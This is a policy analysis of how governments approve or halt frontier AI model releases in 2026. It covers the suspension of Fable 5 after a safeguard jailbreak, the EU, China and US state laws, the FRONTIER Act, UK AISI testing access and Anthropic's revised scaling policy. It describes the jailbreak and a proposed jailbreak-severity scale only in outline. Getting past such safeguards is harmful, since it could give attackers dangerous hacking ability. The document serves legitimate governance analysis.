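OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra to the government for review before it began releasing the model to selected organisations on 3 September. The framework had existed for about a month by then, so officials could have had the full 30 days. It is unclear how long they took, which agencies took part, and whether anyone expressly agreed to the launch.

Astra's smoother release is only weak evidence that the framework works. OpenAI had given the model its own highest risk rating for hacking, limited the full hacking abilities to a small group, and built the public version to refuse advanced hacking requests. Those restrictions may have removed anything the reviewers would have objected to.

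| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | At launch | Before release |
| Length of the restriction or review | 14 days for Mythos 5 at some US organisations, 19 for Fable 5 | Five weeks at most | Unclear |
| Legal basis | Export-control directive | Request from the administration | Voluntary submission |
| Stated reason | Unspecified national security threat, apparently a jailbreak | Cybersecurity risks | Advanced hacking ability, by OpenAI's own rating |
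| Outcome | Restored with a new classifier and wider government access | General release in July | Staged release from 3 September |

The companies also had different histories with the administration. The Fable order extended what Axios calls a long-running battle between the administration and Anthropic over how Anthropic's models may be used. These different histories make the three cases a poor test of which procedure works best, though they don't prove that officials acted out of hostility.

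### The argument over the suspension

Officials had a serious case for acting. Anthropic itself writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards separated Fable from Mythos. The Center for AI Safety points out that if people could easily jailbreak those safeguards, Fable could pose foreseeable risks of a size that would justify government intervention in other technologies. An official on the phone with a leading cloud company on a Thursday night could not easily tell whether a jailbreak was narrow or broad, and might reasonably have wanted the model offline until someone had checked.

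The officials' explanations were less convincing because they implied different remedies. If the problem was the jailbreak, Anthropic could fix it by training a better classifier. But one official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, in which case Anthropic could only wait. The directive was aimed at foreign nationals, which suggested that the company should check people's nationality. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness", which more meetings might have resolved.

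Fable came back to users worldwide, so foreign access can't have been the main obstacle. This supports the reading in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that officials wanted to stop Fable for everyone and used export controls to do it, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down.

The Cato Institute's complaint about heavy sanctions without published reasons or fixed thresholds closely fits this case. Anthropic received a letter with no details of the threat and had no threshold to test its model against. Going to court would have been hard. If the directive rested on the main export control statute, passed in 2018, that statute exempts it from most of the ordinary law on notice and judicial review.

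After the suspension, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks, which could provide part of the missing threshold. The scale considers how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low for added ability, even if it took little effort to use. The companies have an interest in a scale that rarely triggers a shutdown, so the government should test this one on past cases before relying on it.

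Sam Altman objected to the government choosing OpenAI's customers. A company left off an approved list may face attackers without the best defensive tools while its competitor has them, and it may never find out why it was left out. Officials could also use such a list to reward their friends. However, the government knows things about threats to power stations and banks that OpenAI doesn't, and a developer choosing alone might favour whoever pays most. The executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as users who should get help with access. If the government published criteria of that kind and let the developer apply them, it could direct early access to vulnerable users without picking individual firms.

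Some people think the episode shows that the United States needs to require government approval before a model is released to the public. Transformer argues that the administration has effectively created a licensing regime already, because it can and will force a model off the market if it considers the model too dangerous. An official came close to admitting this when he told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Anthropic, the company that lost its models, also believes the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, and wants a statute to define that power, with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

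An objection on 8 June would have done the public far less harm than the one on 12 June, when customers had already begun to build on Fable. But requiring approval before release would have helped only if the officials responsible had known what Amazon's researchers found. CAISI reportedly judged the safeguards very strong, so a review that relied on CAISI alone might have approved Fable, and Amazon could still have phoned two days later. A useful approval process would therefore need to let major cloud companies test the model before officials decide, and to limit the grounds on which officials could reopen the decision afterwards.

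### Who decides, since October 2026

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. The force's reported charter names three vice chairs, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The vice president and the Secretary of War are members. David Sacks, whose phone call reportedly stopped the May signing, is listed as an external participant, so developers at least now know that he is part of the discussion.

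The force has 120 days to report, so its deadline would be 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Its subjects reportedly include standards for advanced models and whether laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches. The force is advisory, and nothing in its reported charter gives it the power to clear a model.

The leaders of the White House AI task force have talked more about verification and incidents than about permission. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, said on 12 October that developers must test their models before release, and that the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done so, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Five days later Clayton described the government as "the cop on the beat", which suggests responding to incidents rather than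 licensing releases. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he calls for prompt reporting of incidents and wants the government to stay informed without holding developers back.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to organise its criminal and civil cases involving AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will keep investigations by different parts of the department from conflicting, and act as the main contact with Clayton's group. This may give developers one place to ask about the Justice Department's position, but a favourable answer wouldn't bind Commerce or the NSA.

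The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the White House appears to have moved away from reviewing models before release. The firm's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the June order with the September accord, which leaves companies largely to police themselves. The latest meeting on the accord supports this view. On 3 December, officials and the six signatories agreed on dates for the companies' own checks, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and will aim to have its independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027. The White House's statement set no date for naming an office to decide on releases.

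The June order is still the most detailed public account of the federal process, and the government still has the power it used to remove Fable. A developer planning a launch in early 2027 should expect more reporting duties and audits, but it can't assume that the government will no longer stop models.

### What a developer can ask for

A developer should first ask which office will decide and for the name of an official there. The National Cyber Director is a sensible first contact because the order involves that office in both designing the framework and the NSA's decision on whether a model is covered. If the Director replies that nobody decides, the developer knows it will launch without approval and can plan for a late objection.

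The developer should then ask for the scope of the clearance in writing. Fable and Mythos used the same underlying model but had different safeguards and groups of users, and the government treated them differently on 26 June. The document should therefore identify the model version, its safeguards, the customers and the cloud services that will offer it. It should also state whether foreign customers and the developer's foreign staff may use the model, because the June directive covered both.

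The most useful page would list each office in section 3 of the order, plus the export control officials at Commerce, and record whether each has agreed, has declined to object or was never consulted. A developer that saw the export officials marked "not consulted" would know to call them next. It could not have learned that from Anthropic's record of ten weeks of meetings.

A company can also ask the government what would make it reopen the decision and how much warning it would give. A modest request would be 24 hours' notice, a copy of the evidence and a call with the agency's own testers, except when an attack is already under way. Anthropic's source described 90 minutes' notice and no details. With a day's notice and a copy of the Amazon report, Anthropic could have shown officials its comparison with weaker models before they acted, and the officials could have asked CAISI whether the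 comparison was sound.

Officials may refuse some of this, and the order gives the developer no right to insist. Even a signed statement might not hold up in court, given the *Merrill* ruling on federal agents who exceed their authority. But an official who has put her agency's agreement in writing will find it harder to claim later that nobody took the release seriously. Colleagues who see their own agency on the list also have a reason to object before the launch.

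The developer should still prepare for a reversal. Anthropic had to cut off every user because it couldn't tell which ones the directive covered. A company that had already verified American hospitals, banks and utilities could have kept them connected that Friday night while it argued about everyone else's access.

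## Writing approval into law

When the US government took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, no federal law had required Anthropic to get permission for the launch, and no law written for AI set out how officials could stop it. A legislature could fill either gap alone. It could require a licence, which would forbid a release until an authority approved it, or it could let developers release models without approval and give an authority the power to intervene later.

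If a developer needs someone else's decision before it can launch a model, the law requires a licence, whatever the law is called. If the developer needs only a document it wrote itself, or a receipt for one, the law requires a report or a filing.

| Law | What the developer needs before release | Does release wait for a yes? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Its own documentation, and a notification for the largest models | No |
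| China's generative AI rules | A security assessment and a completed filing, for services open to the public | In practice, yes |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and a report on the model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar disclosures | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar disclosures, with a yearly audit from 2028 that isn't tied to any launch | No |
| US federal law | Nothing specific to frontier models | No |

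### The European Union's power to stop a model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model for severe risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also promised to send the Commission a safety report, normally by the day the model goes on the market.

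These rules let a provider launch a model after notifying the Commission, even if no official has read the notification. If officials are concerned about the model, they have to use other powers. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the provider reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

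Unlike a regulator that issues licences, the Commission has to find a problem and build a case while people are already using the model. A provider can't tell customers that the EU has approved its model, because the Commission never had to form a view of it.

Once the same Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data will need a certificate from an independent body before sale. Europe's legislators did not set a similar requirement for general-purpose models, though they could have.

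The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to show how it will use its powers. Those powers don't guarantee it early access to models. Castro notes in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that European officials have complained of being left out of some voluntary frontier testing arrangements between developers and other governments.

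### China's filing system

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this requirement broadly to public chatbots. Research and purely internal use are exempt.

The provider first assesses its own service, then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The application includes the self-assessment, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials check the application and question the model themselves. If they are satisfied, they send the case to the national office, which reviews it again and issues a filing number that the service must display. A company that builds on an already registered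 model goes through a simpler local process.

The Chinese term means "filing", but a company can't lawfully open such a service to the public until it has finished the process. Baidu showed its Ernie chatbot to selected users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after officials cleared it. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* quoted an employee of a company that had failed at the first attempt without a clear explanation. The company passed on its second attempt, after a process that took months.

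The examination is mostly about content. A technical standard from February 2024, since replaced by a national one, lists 31 risks in five groups, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. Assessors put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer.

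Those pass marks would be far too low for the dangers that frontier-safety proposals address. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. Regulators may tolerate that rate for insults, but a model that gave working instructions for a pathogen one time in ten would be a disaster. Under the 2024 standard, providers are supposed to watch for self-replication, deception and help with biological weapons, but the standard includes no test for them. China does have a real approval requirement, but it was designed mainly to control what chatbots tell the public.

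A World Internet Conference report, with leaders from Beijing and Cambridge, recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it, but they don't have to wait between publishing the report and deploying the model. The attorney general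 can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the report is false. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait leave people exposed. SB 53 is therefore meant to produce evidence in the meantime. It relies on companies to manage risks and disclose how they do so, and on government bodies to check their claims. Those checks can happen long after a model is in use.

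New York came closer to restricting releases. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state could only have challenged that judgement later, so the ban would not have amounted to a licensing requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments dropped the ban and made the law similar to California's. From 1 January 2027, it will require safety disclosures and incident reports, with an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

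Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit of whether a developer follows its own safeguards, starting in 2028. A developer that fails the audit can still release a model, unless another law prevents it.

The federal government may also challenge state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a December 2025 presidential order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Shortly before each launch, a release team should check which state duties still apply.

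### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The most detailed federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require any developer of a frontier model to publish a report on the model before or at launch, much as in California, and would place further duties on larger developers.

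One of those duties resembles a licence but works more like company registration. Starting a year after enactment, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives the Commerce Department official who receives it no power to reject it because a model is dangerous.

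The bill does create true licences, but they are for inspectors rather than developers. The biggest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The organisation would report at least every six months, and sooner if new information overturned an earlier finding. If it reported on 1 March and the developer launched a new model the next day, the next regular report might not arrive until the end of August.

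The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means, roughly, one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The order must describe the danger and state what would end the suspension. Normally the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, which leaves the Secretary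 only a few days after the decision deadline to replace it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

Under the bill, a developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and on the bill's timetable that suspension could have ended before any judge considered whether the danger was real. Anthropic would still have been better off than it was in June, because it would have had a written account of the danger and a list of conditions for making the model available again.

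The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes these orders as the only way any federal actor could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would include the president. But officials gave Anthropic a different reason in June, an unexplained "national security threat". If they cited it again, a court would have to decide whether they were really acting on the kind of risk the bill covers. Congress could prevent that dispute by extending the clause to any order that takes a frontier model off the market for safety or security reasons.

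The bill does not require approval before a model's release, and it would also have stopped states from requiring it. Section 9 bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including any requirement to obtain "approval as a condition of" release. The bill grew out of a broader draft, which Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. He nonetheless thought that the draft's sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

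The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. As of late November she had not released the full text.

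An order to correct safeguards could come close to conditional approval if officials issued it before a launch. They could do that only if they saw the model early enough, so the first thing to look for in the new text is when they would see it.

### Proposals for a real gate

Some proposals would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues that every frontier model should have to pass a review before it reaches the American public. He points out that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone, in government or outside it, to decide before launch whether to block a model.

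Sexton leaves open whether CAISI or licensed private verifiers should decide. CAISI could use classified information easily but answers to the White House. Private verifiers might move faster and resist political pressure, but the developers would pay them. He wants any refusal to be temporary and reversible where possible, and would give defenders of critical infrastructure access before everyone else.

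*Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal for approval of the largest AI projects, would require a developer to get a regulator's permission before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. If the regulator refused permission to train, the model would never exist. This would address dangers inside the company, such as those behind the attack on Hugging Face, which a check at launch comes too late to prevent. But the regulator would have to judge a model that nobody could yet test, relying on the developer's plans and its experience with smaller models.

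Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act would license companies as well as test models. According to Broadband Breakfast, AI companies would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release. Requiring a charter could keep a reckless company out of the business, but a vote in Congress on a single company would invite heavy lobbying, and ten years is a long term for a company that may release several models a year.

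Two other bills also restrict launches. A Senate bill makes deployment depend on a federal evaluation programme. The American AI Security Act restricts launches too, but still lets a developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline.

### The argument over a mandatory gate

Supporters of an approval law argue first that some harm can't be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the power to withdraw the model is worth very little. The argument is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Anthropic took Fable offline less than five hours after the written order arrived, although attackers could have kept anything they had already made with it. A legislature that wanted a narrow approval requirement could therefore start with models whose weights will be published and models that might help someone build a biological weapon.

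Equal treatment is another reason for writing approval into law. A developer that waits three weeks for outside tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. Sexton adds that officials should treat similar models alike. He believes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable, and doubts that a phone call about a flaw in GPT-5.5 would have led to the same order.

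Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, replies that foreign developers would escape the rule, which is only partly true. Sexton's review would cover any laboratory that releases a frontier model in the United States, so a Chinese company selling access there would also have to wait. But no American agency could stop people from downloading weights from a foreign website. The review would therefore give hospitals and banks about a year to repair their software if the best foreign open models are a year behind, but very little time if they are only a month behind.

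Delay is the most common objection. Castro points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while developers often produce new models within months. Sexton accepts that agencies such as the FDA can be very slow. A statute could set a limit of 30 days, but the EPA's record with new chemicals shows that an agency with too few staff can miss its deadlines. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. If a legislature required approval without funding the reviews, it would cause the delays that Castro predicts.

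The tests may also be too weak to justify approval. CAISI reportedly thought Fable's safeguards very strong, and Amazon's researchers still got past them. A flawed approval might do more harm than none if it led customers to drop their own precautions. Sexton concedes that calling a model safe "is an assessment, not a scientific fact", and wants oversight to continue after release. Any statute should be worded to reflect this. An agency could certify that it had run certain tests and found no reason to stop the release, and it could defend that claim if the model later failed.

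Both sides cite the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Castro says it shows how a government could punish a company by holding up all its releases. Sexton answers that the government already has that veto and uses it without rules. He is right about June, but an approval requirement would still let officials apply pressure at every launch, not just in an emergency. Private verifiers would reduce that risk but add a commercial one, since a verifier that refuses approval may lose a client. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary at the Commerce Department would license the verifiers and would at least have to revoke the licence of any that had lost its independence or approved inadequate safeguards.

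Established companies might gain from an approval requirement because they can afford it. The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as one with at least $50 million in revenue over three years and at least $1 billion in AI spending. If a review cost $5 million, a developer at the revenue threshold would pay a tenth of its three-year revenue, while one with $5 billion would pay a thousandth. For either, the fee would be at most half a per cent of its AI spending. Waiting for approval would probably hurt a young company more than the fee, because the company may have only one model to sell. Reviewing applications in the order they arrive would help it more than a discount on the fee.

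### Constitutional limits in the United States

Castro also argues that a model is an information product, closer to a book than to a drug, and that Americans have long rejected government approval before publication. Courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. If models count as speech under the First Amendment, courts could strike down a law that requires approval before release.

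In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that a carefully written approval requirement would survive in court. Both work for organisations concerned with catastrophic AI risk, which gives them reason to hope so, but they describe the obstacles in detail. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and probably the text that people produce with a model. They doubt that courts would protect the model's weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read as an argument.

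The closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who in the 1990s needed a government licence to publish his encryption program abroad. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. It left open whether object code, the version computers run, would get the same protection. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. The question remains unsettled, and a developer could fairly argue that a language model differs from other software because its function is to produce language.

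In an American court, what an agency tests for may matter as much as what it regulates. A rule that blocks a model because it can break into a power station targets something the model does. China's rules block services for the political content they produce, and an American court would almost certainly strike down a similar test.

Whatever the courts decide about speech, an agency can't require approval for model releases on its own. Under the "major questions" doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that approval regulation would need a new statute. They also warn that ordinary agency rulemaking may be too slow for AI. They advise Congress to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, so that a company refused approval knows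 what it can contest.

If a court treated the release of a model as speech, the statute would also need strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must, within a short fixed period, either issue a licence or go to court to stop the film. The censor must also prove that the film is not protected speech. A rule that blocks a model until the agency decides, however long that takes, would probably fail that test. The EPA's rule for chemicals works this way. Congress would therefore have to give the agency enough staff to reach a decision and defend it in court within weeks.

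## Keeping an approval in force after release

Even an approval that survives a court challenge can stop being valid while customers are using the model. The developer may change the model or its safeguards, a condition of the approval may go unmet, the approver may withdraw it, or the rule that required it may change. These problems have different remedies, so a release team should know how to recognize each one.

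| What happens | Sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its safeguards change | The version in use differs from the version in the approval | Restore the approved version or ask for a new review |
| Someone misses a condition | A report, test or repair is overdue | Do the work and tell the approver before she asks |
| The approver withdraws | A call, letter or order to stop | Ask for the reasons and what would restore consent |
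| Someone rewrites the rule | A new edition of a policy, contract or law | Check whether existing approvals survive and who decides next time |

Withdrawal is the easiest change to notice. The US government, for example, made Anthropic take Fable 5 offline three days after launch. The European Commission's power to restrict a model would have a similar effect, although the Commission doesn't have to approve the model first. A changed safeguard is harder to notice, because an engineer can loosen a filter in an afternoon and customers may see only that the model refuses less often. A rewritten rule may not affect the current model, in which case the approver finds out months later, when the developer releases the next model without seeking approval.

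### Whether ratification makes agreements last

A formal vote might protect an approval against some of this. In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), the political scientist Lisa Martin argues that legislatures make a country's international promises more credible. She studied American economic sanctions, food aid, the choice between treaties and executive agreements, and the building of the European Union. Foreign governments can follow the debates in an open legislature, so they learn early which promises it will support. The legislature also controls laws and money needed to carry out a promise. In Martin's account, even bitter arguments between a government and its legislature can help if the legislature has an established role in the process.

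Later research has tried to measure whether governments keep promises because they made them formally. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied an optional commitment by members of the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions. She found that concern for reputation explained which governments complied. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same commitment and concluded that most of the apparent effect came from the kind of government that chose to commit. Simmons and Hopkins replied that year by comparing governments that had committed with similar ones that hadn't, and still found an effect.

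Some evidence from treaties supports the role of legislatures. Using a method meant to account for governments choosing which treaties to join, Lupu (2015) found that human rights treaties improved governments' behaviour more where legislatures had greater power to block the executive. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) found that American agreements the Senate had approved as treaties lasted longer than executive agreements.

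Selection is a serious problem because a negotiator may never sign a deal that her side would refuse to ratify. Suppose negotiators could make 100 deals. Forty are sturdy, with a 90 per cent chance of lasting five years, and sixty are fragile, with a 40 per cent chance. If all 100 go ahead, 60 last. Now suppose a ratifier would pass every sturdy deal but only 20 of the fragile ones, and the negotiators drop the other 40. Of the 60 deals that remain, 44 last, or 73 per cent. The survival rate has risen by 13 percentage points, although the vote hasn't made any deal stronger.

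Two American agreements illustrate the difficulty. The Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, and it lasted 31 years, until the United States accused Russia of breaking it and withdrew in 2019. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. President Obama had not submitted that deal to the Senate as a treaty, and his Secretary of State told Congress that treaties could no longer pass. The lack of a Senate vote may have made the Iran deal easier to abandon, but the opposition that made a vote unwinnable would have threatened the deal anyway.

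High compliance can also mean that a promise required little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this objection in 1996 about the good compliance record of treaties in general. A developer that promises 20 days of restricted access when it had already planned 25 will keep its promise, but the approver will gain nothing from it.

For AI releases, this evidence suggests that asking the board and the agency's superiors to vote will probably screen out some deals that would have collapsed, which is useful even if the vote has no other effect. But a director who signs once and never sees another report is not comparable to Martin's legislatures. To make a particular approval last, a developer and an agency should prefer approvers who will still control something the deal needs in its second month, such as staff, money or access to the model.

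### AISI's access to American models in 2026

The UK's AISI has no such control over the companies whose models it tests. It gets access before release under voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 it lost some of that access.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, though it gave American bodies access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI's access therefore differed between companies even within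 the same week.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold their new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If the official was right, American officials must have either finished testing Astra before AISI did its own tests or made an exception for it.

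AISI had agreements with the developers, but in practice those agreements also needed the White House's approval. If the companies wanted to share their models and held back only because of the request, this was involuntary defection. A better contract could not have prevented it, because the companies would still have had reason to fear offending the government that had taken Fable offline in June.

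According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had reversed its position. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI had access to the latest models. The Telegraph wrote that he had lobbied for the change, but Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives.

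His announcement proved less than the headlines suggested. The Indian Express notes that he didn't list all the models AISI was testing and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The one model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, belongs to Google, while the reported American request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Opus 5.5 had already been on sale for 20 days by then, so AISI could still look for flaws in it but could no longer get them fixed before the launch.

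Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He answered that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but said conversations with the Americans had made him very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. Conversations are a weak basis for an agreement, because later officials may interpret them differently or not know about them.

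Staff in the American offices change often. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, CAISI's director lost the job in April within days of his appointment, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. This gives the US government a practical reason to want British help, but it doesn't give Britain a right to the models.

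Anthropic's next launch would be a good test of the restored access, but it may be some time away. The company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic's November pause was voluntary. Until February 2026, company policy appeared to require a pause in some circumstances. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set safeguards for each level of dangerous ability. If a model was about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic pledged to stop developing and deploying it until they were. The version of 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge.

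The main reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives is that one company can't control the overall risk. If Anthropic paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the change. It had found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial might have helped, but such studies took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Governments had also moved slowly on safety, and one company could not build some of the safeguards for later levels alone. The research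 organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model's weights as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund mention another justification in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research centre GovAI. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger a costly pause.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable. A pause would have shown governments that the company considered the danger serious, and they doubt that governments would take the same warning if Anthropic admitted to high risk in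 a published report and then launched the model. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, but the second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the company didn't correct the impression that its pledge was binding. They still came to prefer an openly weaker policy to one that Anthropic would not have followed. Their argument is reasonable with regard to the company's honesty, but it does little for anyone who had relied on the pledge.

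The clause on amendments deserved more attention than the pledge. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board has only to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving them, so no outsider has a veto. When the board approved the February rewrite, the trust's appointees did not yet hold a majority of its seats. Before the rewrite, the publication Obsolete had asked what such a commitment meant if Anthropic could change it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that a spokesperson disagreed that the company could update the policy "at any time" and cited the amendment procedure.

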